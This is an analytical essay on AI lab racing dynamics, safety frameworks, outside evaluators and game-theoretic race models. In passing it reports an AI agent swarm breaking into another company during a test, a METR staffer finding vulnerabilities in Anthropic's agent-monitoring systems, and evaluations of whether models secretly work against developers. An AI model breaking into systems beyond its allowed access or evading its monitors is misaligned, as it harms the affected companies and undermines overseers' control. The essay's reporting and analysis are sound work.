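Some invented numbers show the difference between replacing a careless lab and adding a careful one. Suppose three careless labs each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. If a careful lab with a 2% chance replaces one of them, the total falls to 9.7%. If it joins them as a fourth, the total rises to 13.3%. To bring the total back to 11.5%, the careful lab would have to get each of the others to cut its risk from 4% to about 3.35%, or by roughly a sixth. This calculation leaves out any effect on the speed of AI development. It also leaves out any use of the careful lab's AI to defend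 against the others, which Amodei counts as a benefit.

Anthropic has probably won some customers who might otherwise have paid OpenAI, but it has probably also attracted people who might not have worked on frontier models at all. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of its staff work on making models more capable because they believe it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It gives no source for the number. If the claim is even roughly right, Anthropic's reputation for caring has added skilled people to the race.

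Anthropic's example may also make it easier for others to build AI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He quoted a critic, Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried but said that by building AI the company "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Every lab can cite the others as its reason for continuing, and the more labs do so, the more likely it is that somebody will build AI anyway.

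The argument about authoritarian powers is a little different, because an American company can't take the place of a Chinese one, only stay ahead of it. Amodei thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz thinks it is even bigger. The threat from China is a reason for some company in a democracy to be at the frontier, but OpenAI and Google would be there without Anthropic.

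### How good practice is supposed to spread

A careful lab that adds to the field therefore has to make its rivals safer. Amodei's account of how it does this is the "race to the top." In his November essay, he says the phrase means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting something like market pressure push other companies to adopt it, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

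Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. This is believable, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and the only evidence is his word. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

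Amodei says customers sometimes have a similar effect. In a mid-2025 article carried by Mint, The Economist reported that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and that they, too, wanted trustworthy and reliable AI. That gives rivals a commercial reason to make their models dependable, but less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't their customers. Anthropic has also lost customers because of its strict biological filters, which shows that some buyers want less caution.

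Regulators can impose safety practices on companies that recruits and customers fail to persuade. Once a few labs have published their safety procedures, legislators can see that publishing them is practical and require every lab to do it. Anthropic helped pass such laws in California and New York in 2025 and supported another in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei says rival companies have been coming around to positions Anthropic has advocated for years.

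### The safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three have much the same structure. The company tests its models for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and commits to applying stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability.

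The order of publication fits Amodei's account, but others were also pushing the labs in the same direction. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting such policies in September 2023. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before a second summit, in Seoul, at which sixteen companies promised to publish one. Anthropic published first, which probably made the idea easier to adopt, but we can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI and Google would have written something similar without its example.

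OpenAI's first version copied much of the substance of Anthropic's policy, at least on paper. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI ruled out releasing a model it still rated "high" risk after safeguards, or further developing one it rated "critical". Google DeepMind at first copied the form of the policy more than the commitment, since it called its framework exploratory and planned to put it into effect by early 2025.

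The practice has lasted and is now common. In December 2025 METR updated its list of the elements that AI companies' safety policies share, and the laws that Anthropic supported require developers to disclose their safety procedures. But Anthropic wrote the weaker compliance framework on Calvin's list to satisfy California's law. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company can give the state one framework and use another "for real". Anthropic has also dropped the strictest promise in its original framework, its commitment to pause.

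### Outside evaluators inside the company

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

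Here the influence is clear, because Altman was replying to Amodei. But OpenAI had let outsiders in before either man made his promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at the company investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to criticise publicly. Anthropic had been more restrictive at first, as Reuters had reported that week that both it and OpenAI sought significant control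 over what outside reviewers could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz set out their terms on thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
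| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, and prior approval for which staff it may interview |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
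| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of OpenAI's four evaluators has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, though Mowshowitz considers that the main reason to have them. They also can't read its internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots", in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other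 staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

It is also unclear how much of what OpenAI did in November was due to Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which AI companies accepted independent assessments, but did not mention Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presented the agreements as forced by political pressure, and noted that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. But Mowshowitz welcomed them as voluntary. Anthropic's example probably explains the wording of Altman's promise better than it explains the more limited programme that followed.

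Even limited access can be useful. Earlier in 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Assessors at OpenAI had only just started work when Amodei published his November essay. If they find similar flaws and OpenAI fixes them, he can cite a rival that became safer partly because of Anthropic.

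### Does it have to lead?

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic pushes other companies to hurry toward superintelligence by building ever more capable models, even as its good behavior encourages them to copy its precautions. He considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he doesn't think their spread makes up for the added hurry. He also argues that Anthropic could set the same example if its models were only the second most capable.

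In his October reply to Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei called the race to the top "hugely more effective" from the frontier. But in his November essay he concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. These statements are consistent if "at the frontier" includes a close second place. On that reading, though, they don't show that Anthropic needs to be first, and they are hard to reconcile with the company's earlier comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

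The two cases of copying don't show it either. In September 2023 Anthropic was well behind OpenAI commercially, and OpenAI still published a comparable framework within three months. By September 2026 Anthropic was in a much stronger position, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day but has so far delivered less than it promised. Two cases can't settle how much a lead adds, but they suggest that to be copied, a company needs a respected voice and models good enough to be taken seriously. Anthropic had both when it was behind.

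Other labs can start good practices too. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, on thezvi, that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over successive rounds of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI asked other labs to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to track the pace of progress. The evidence that fear drives OpenAI's leaders is weaker than the evidence that it drives Amodei, so either OpenAI's leaders are more concerned than the evidence suggests, or a lab can try to start a race to the top for other reasons.

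In response to the charge that leading speeds everyone up, Amodei says Anthropic has tried to manage the tension and has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. That shows he takes the problem seriously, but not how large it is. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure doesn't show how rivals responded, but they would have an obvious reason to hurry if they saw a leading competitor moving that much faster.

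### Safer than its rivals, or safer for the world

Amodei says Anthropic's strategy can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Being safer than OpenAI isn't enough to achieve that, since the fourth lab in the invented example was the safest and still raised the total risk.

Most of the evidence for the claim would have to come from other companies. Internal records or former employees might show that OpenAI or Google adopted a precaution only because Anthropic had. Incident reports might then show whether the precaution prevented anything serious. The records would also have to show how Anthropic's releases affected its rivals' schedules, such as whether OpenAI shortened testing or moved up a release because a new Claude model was coming. Amodei's evidence from recruits concerns only the precautions. If rivals lost more safety by cutting testing than they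 gained by copying Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic's presence could raise the total risk even if every story about the recruits is true.

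## The case that labs can care about safety and still race

Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, who both left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, vouch for the sincerity of their former colleagues but reject the strategy those colleagues follow. They think a lab can race, meaning that it develops AI faster and with less care than it would if no rival were close, precisely because its staff fear a catastrophe and trust nobody else to prevent one.

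### Two people who left

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, announced his resignation on X on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in Financial Express, 2026). He thought that trying to solve alignment at speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed.

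Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* the next day, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what competitive pressure would do later. He also sensed "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

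Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he believes what he wrote. It doesn't show that he is right, any more than a chief executive's sacrifice would, and four months is a short time to judge a company. But Samuel Marks, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic, gives much the same explanation. He said that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

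Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026, updated 1 December), he says he is confident that Dario Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Zarkesh argues that people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromising on safety to stay ahead. He sees this in the history of the company's strategy. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to want progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then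 build the next ones. On his account, the staff cared about safety throughout but drew a different conclusion from that concern each time.

Zarkesh believes Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and by giving Chinese developers better models to distill. He is more troubled by the company's attitude to its rivals. Anthropic justifies its lead partly by saying it can't trust anyone else to lead, so a kinder view of OpenAI would weaken the case for its own work. He thinks this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of Sam Altman. Employees have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might do harm.

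The letter contains no estimate of how much Anthropic sped up the field, although Amodei concedes that a leading company does accelerate it. An incentive to distrust OpenAI doesn't make the distrust mistaken. Zarkesh has an incentive too, since someone who has given up a job he was proud of would like to think he was right to leave. His letter is most useful as a description of how good motives could produce a race, which readers can examine without deciding whether he is right about Anthropic.

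### Why two careful labs might race

Imagine two labs that care only about minimising the chance of catastrophe. Each can be careful or race, and whichever wins will build the AI that determines what happens to everyone. If only one lab races, it wins. Otherwise each has an even chance.

In an invented example, each of two labs believes that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it wins carefully and 15% if it wins by racing. It trusts its rival much less, and puts the risk at 30% if the rival wins carefully and 40% if the rival wins by racing. Each lab is equally likely to win if both are careful or both race. If both are careful, each expects a risk of 17.5%, halfway between 5% and 30%. If both race, the expected risk rises to 27.5%, halfway between 15% and 40%.

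| A lab's own choice | Risk it expects if the rival is careful | Risk it expects if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 17.5% | 40% |
| Race | 15% | 27.5% |

Racing looks safer to each lab whatever the other does. Against a careful rival, racing lowers the risk a lab expects from 17.5% to 15%, and against a racing rival, from 40% to 27.5%. So both race and expect a risk of 27.5%, though they would have expected only 17.5% if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the two labs want the same thing and the players in the usual version are selfish.

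The two labs can't both be right about which is safer. But whichever is right, if both race, the overall risk rises by ten percentage points, because racing adds ten points to the winner's risk and doesn't change either lab's chance of winning. If both labs were as safe as each believes itself to be, racing would raise the real risk from 5% to 15%.

If each lab instead trusts the other as much as itself, it expects a 5% risk from any careful winner and a 15% risk from any racing one. Mutual care is then stable, because a lab that broke away to race would raise the risk from 5% to 15%. This doesn't require complete trust. Mutual care is stable as long as each lab puts the risk from a careful rival below 25%, because the average of 5% and 25% is 15%, the same risk the lab would face if it alone raced.

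Partial trust can still lead labs to race. Suppose each lab puts the risk from its rival at 20% if the rival is careful and 30% if it races. If both labs are careful, each estimates the overall risk at 12.5%, compared with 15% if it races alone. But if its rival races, a lab faces a 30% risk by being careful and 22.5% by racing too. Each lab therefore does best by matching the other, and being careful lowers its risk only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be careful. Outside evaluators could help by reporting what each lab is doing.

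An enforced rule against racing would help even labs that thought the worst of each other, cutting the risk from 27.5% to 17.5% by their original estimates. A lab can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while declining to slow down alone, though sceptics often take this combination as proof of bad faith. In July 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg signed a statement making roughly this request. Financial Express reported that they and more than a thousand other employees of frontier labs wrote that companies were under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

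However, Zarkesh expects any rules to leave ambiguities and judgement calls, even with evaluators inside the labs, and thinks each lab will have to trust that its competitors are trying to keep to the spirit of an agreement.

### Enmity, rivals and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a more general race, with any number of teams and any level of precaution. The three wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two years before OpenAI was founded.

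In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

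A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who succeeds. Teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

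- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 when it would have got 1 − e.
- Its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n. The teams therefore choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with enmity and the number of teams.

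The paper also solves the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

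Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because it lets teams see when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by skimping on safety. When every team knows everything, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front.

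The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a race can be safer if teams know every team's capability rather than only their own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs can compare their models on public tests within days of a release. They still don't know exactly what their rivals are training, but their situation is probably closer to the more dangerous end of the table than it was in 2013.

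Zarkesh called OpenAI's release of its pretraining figures in November 2026 "a true olive branch", because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. In the Armstrong model, figures like these could increase the danger by revealing how close the competitors are. But the paper adds that secrecy can obstruct the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. OpenAI's disclosure may therefore reduce the danger if it leads to an agreement on pace, and increase the danger if rivals use the figures only to measure how far behind they are. Zarkesh also concedes that OpenAI may have proposed this measure because it would suit OpenAI.

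Enmity is different from the distrust in the two-lab example. In the Armstrong model, labs that wanted only to avoid catastrophe, and didn't care who built AI, would have an enmity of 0 and would take every precaution. The labs in the example race anyway because they expect their rival's AI to fail. Amodei has given reasons of both kinds. He doubts that every developer will be careful, and he also objects to authoritarian governments controlling AI, even if it works perfectly. Evidence of good precautions at a Chinese lab should reduce the first worry but not the second.

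Both models describe a single choice and a single winner, whereas real labs release new systems every few months and can reward or punish what their rivals did last time. Such repetition can sustain cooperation even between parties that distrust each other. Both models also rule out a race to the top by assumption, because a careful lab's example can't change a rival's habits. Customers never pay extra for a reliable product, governments never intervene, and no lab can decline to take part. The models take distrust and enmity as given, so they can't represent Zarkesh's suspicion that competing makes labs think worse of each other. They show that sincere labs could end up racing, but we need historical evidence to find out whether real ones did.

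### Labs founded on distrust

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The two men and several others announced OpenAI that December.

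Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, Musk said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Page replied that it would be fine so long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Musk said this was why OpenAI existed, and that he had wanted the opposite of Google, by which he meant an open-source nonprofit (The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*). He was trying to win a case, which the jury later rejected, but a message he wrote in 2016 supports the general account. In it he wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that, according to two OpenAI co-founders, he feared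 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create a dictatorship with AI. Musk therefore seems to have felt both distrust and enmity, since he thought Page was careless about extinction and feared what Hassabis might do if he succeeded.

OpenAI's founders planned some precautions. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Seven people who had worked at OpenAI nevertheless founded Anthropic in 2021 because, they said, they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that they also believed safety research required building advanced models, which meant Anthropic would compete with the company it criticized.

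The evidence about xAI is weaker. Fortune (2023) reported that by November 2023 Musk was offering Grok as a rival to ChatGPT and complaining about what had become of OpenAI, which he had hoped would be a counterweight to Google. That fits a third lab founded out of distrust, this time of both predecessors, but it fits equally well with a businessman wanting to compete with partners he had fallen out with. He later sued OpenAI for becoming a for-profit company, although xAI was one itself. When his lawyers wanted to question a witness about the risk of extinction, the judge remarked that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company in "the exact space".

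Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that the founding of OpenAI, and then Anthropic's split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He competes with both companies, so his criticism of Anthropic is not neutral, but his remark about OpenAI's founding is against his own interest.

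If these accounts are right, people who feared AI at least twice responded to a lab they distrusted by founding another. Armstrong and colleagues recommended the reverse. They thought encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and that dividing a team would help only in very specific situations. In their model, when enmity between teams is at its maximum and the teams know nothing about capabilities, going from two teams to four raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

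The effect may have been much smaller. Meta and the Chinese developers would presumably have entered the field even if a few Californian founders had trusted each other. Some of the researchers who joined OpenAI and Anthropic would have built similar models at Google. And a field that Google dominated could have been dangerous in other ways, especially if Musk's account of Page's views is accurate.

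### When distrust is justified

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founders distrusted OpenAI because they had worked there. Other insiders have since given reasons for such distrust. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Helen Toner said that Altman gave OpenAI's board no advance notice of ChatGPT and misled it about the company's safety standards, as Lazzaro (2024) reported for Fortune. Murati now runs a competing company, and Toner sat on the board that dismissed Altman, so neither is a neutral witness. But both accuse him of misleading them about safety.

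Zarkesh accepts part of this. In his letter, as IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* relayed it in Chinese from Business Insider, he grants that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, and recalls that OpenAI's apparent carelessness once frightened him too. After hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, many of them at other labs, he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. Those conversations may have corrected a bias, or he may have found it hard to think badly of people he had met and liked.

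Even when a lab is right that its rival is more dangerous, the case for racing depends less on how dangerous the rival is than on whether it would race anyway. In the two-lab example, racing against a careful rival lowers the risk only from 17.5% to 15%, and if the rival notices and starts racing too, the risk rises to 27.5%. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of provoking the rival is below 20%. But if the rival is going to race in any case, racing cuts the risk from 40% to 27.5%.

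Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, which is some evidence that rivals will go ahead even if one lab waits. But Anthropic was a small company acting alone, and it had not asked OpenAI for anything in return. Google loosened its internal reviews only after ChatGPT alarmed it, which suggests that labs do respond to one another. A company that reacts so strongly to a rival's release might also react to a rival's restraint, if it could be sure the restraint was real.

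In September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation, several lab leaders agreed that it was time to slow down. China dismissed the American executives' worries as "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. China's response gives some support to people at Anthropic who think at least one competitor will race whatever Anthropic does. It is less relevant to OpenAI, whose chief scientist wrote around the same time that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

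Coxon wants researchers to press for pacing agreements between labs, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). Any such agreement would suit some labs better than others. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to almost every mechanism, and that even its leaders may struggle to tell whether those objections come from a wish to stay ahead.

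## Whether people who care about a risk judge it correctly

Zarkesh worries that lab leaders may be unable to tell a sound objection from a convenient one. They could also fail to tell a sound estimate of the danger from a convenient one. People who care about a risk have a reason to study it, but they can still be wrong about how large it is or what would reduce it.

People who plainly care about AI catastrophe disagree widely about the odds. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, puts them above 10% within a decade. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that he was speaking for himself and calls such near-term fears an outlier even among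 safety researchers. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, with no deadline. These people were answering somewhat different questions, but their answers differ too much for concern alone to be a reliable guide to the size of the risk.

### Who ends up founding a lab

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined cases in which several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish the work. If even one scientist thinks publishing would do more good than harm, the information gets out, no matter how many colleagues disagree.

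Suppose an act is worth −1 to the world, so nobody should do it. Each person who could do it estimates its value independently and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors in these estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, so nobody is biased, and a standard deviation of 1. One person alone acts only when the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time.

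| People able to act | Chance that somebody acts if any positive estimate is enough | Chance if each person waits for an estimate above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

Those who act also believe in what they are doing. On average they estimate the act's value at about +0.5, when its true value is −1. An observer who interviewed them would find sincere people with honest reasons but learn little about the act's true value, because the people with negative estimates did not act. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

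They recommend that people in this position defer more to the group. If the five averaged their estimates and acted only on a positive average, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to about 1%. People who can't consult one another can each set a higher bar for acting, as in the last column of the table. An act that really is good would usually still go ahead. If it were worth +1, at least one of the five would clear the higher bar 97% of the time.

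The model is a better fit for whoever first decides to pursue advanced AI than for Anthropic. By 2021 other companies were already building it, so Anthropic's founders were choosing whether to join a race that would continue without them. But labs keep facing new decisions that any one of them can make alone, such as when to let AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. If each lab judges for itself when that is safe, the most optimistic lab goes first and the others may feel they have to follow.

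Real founders' errors aren't independent either, since many of them have read the same papers and some have worked in the same offices. If five people made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one of them would act would be 16%, the same as for one person alone. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make the founders' agreement weaker evidence.

Selection can occur even when founders are worried about the danger. Marks reported greater concern among senior staff, which would be surprising if labs selected people for low estimates of the risk, but makes sense if they select people who believe their own lab reduces it. Suppose two people both think AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone. The one who thinks the figure would be 35% without Anthropic can work there with a clear conscience, while the one who thinks Anthropic raises the risk will decline the job or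 resign, as Coxon did. An outsider should therefore give more weight to the staff's fear of AI than to their confidence in Anthropic, because they were selected for that confidence.

In his November essay, Amodei recalls that by 2016 the "haunting question" was whether to work in AI at all, and that part of his answer was that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build it. Others who faced the same question stayed out. Anyone who answered differently would be unlikely to become chief executive of a frontier lab, so a chief executive giving this answer is no evidence that it is right.

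### When the answer matters to the person judging

Selection can mislead even when everybody's judgement is unbiased. But having a stake in the answer can also bias the judgement itself.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed how much a judge who had read the same file awarded, and a close guess earned a small bonus. Each pair then had half an hour to settle. Delay cost both students money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure applied.

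Some pairs of students learned their roles before they read the file, and others learned them afterwards. Everyone read the same evidence and had the same reason to guess accurately. When students knew their roles first, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 higher on average than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen during reading, because students who knew their roles weighed each piece of evidence with a side already in mind.

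Three of the four researchers repeated the lawsuit experiment in *Creating Convergence* (1997). Pairs bargaining in the usual way again disagreed, by about $22,000, and 35% failed to settle. When the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to less than $5,000 and the failure rate to 4%. Warning people about the bias did much less. In a survey of this research, Babcock and Loewenstein reported that students who read a description of the bias expected it in their opponents but did not correct for it in themselves. The two also worked on a study of Pennsylvania teachers' pay, in which unions and school boards each had to name comparable districts. The unions named better-paid ones, and strikes were more common where the two sides' lists differed more. The bias has appeared several times, including among professionals with real money at stake, although these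 studies come from one overlapping group of researchers.

Like the students, AI executives have a role before they read the evidence, but they have much more at stake. The evidence is also ambiguous enough to leave room for bias. METR studied how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic and found that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

However, a student who guessed wrong about the judge lost a dollar or so, while an executive who underestimates the risk of extinction may die of the mistake. The executive therefore has a strong reason to get the answer right that the students didn't have. The students also got their roles at random, whereas founders choose theirs, so the experiments can't show whether a chief executive believes AI can be made safe because he runs an AI company or runs the company because he already believed it.

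The bias, if it exists, doesn't seem to have led Anthropic's staff to think AI is harmless. It could more easily lead even people who are terrified of AI to the comfortable answer on narrower questions, such as whether rivals are worse, whether a test result crosses a threshold, or whether a pause would help.

People outside the labs make mistakes too, and their mistakes don't always favor their cause. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR eventually estimated a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI then published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. It isn't yet clear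 whose estimate will hold up, but forecasters can evidently be wrong even when they own no shares in a lab.

### How hard alignment is

The argument over who judges well reflects a disagreement about the problem itself. Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the view that the danger comes from mistakes and that a competent, moderately cautious company can avoid enough of them.

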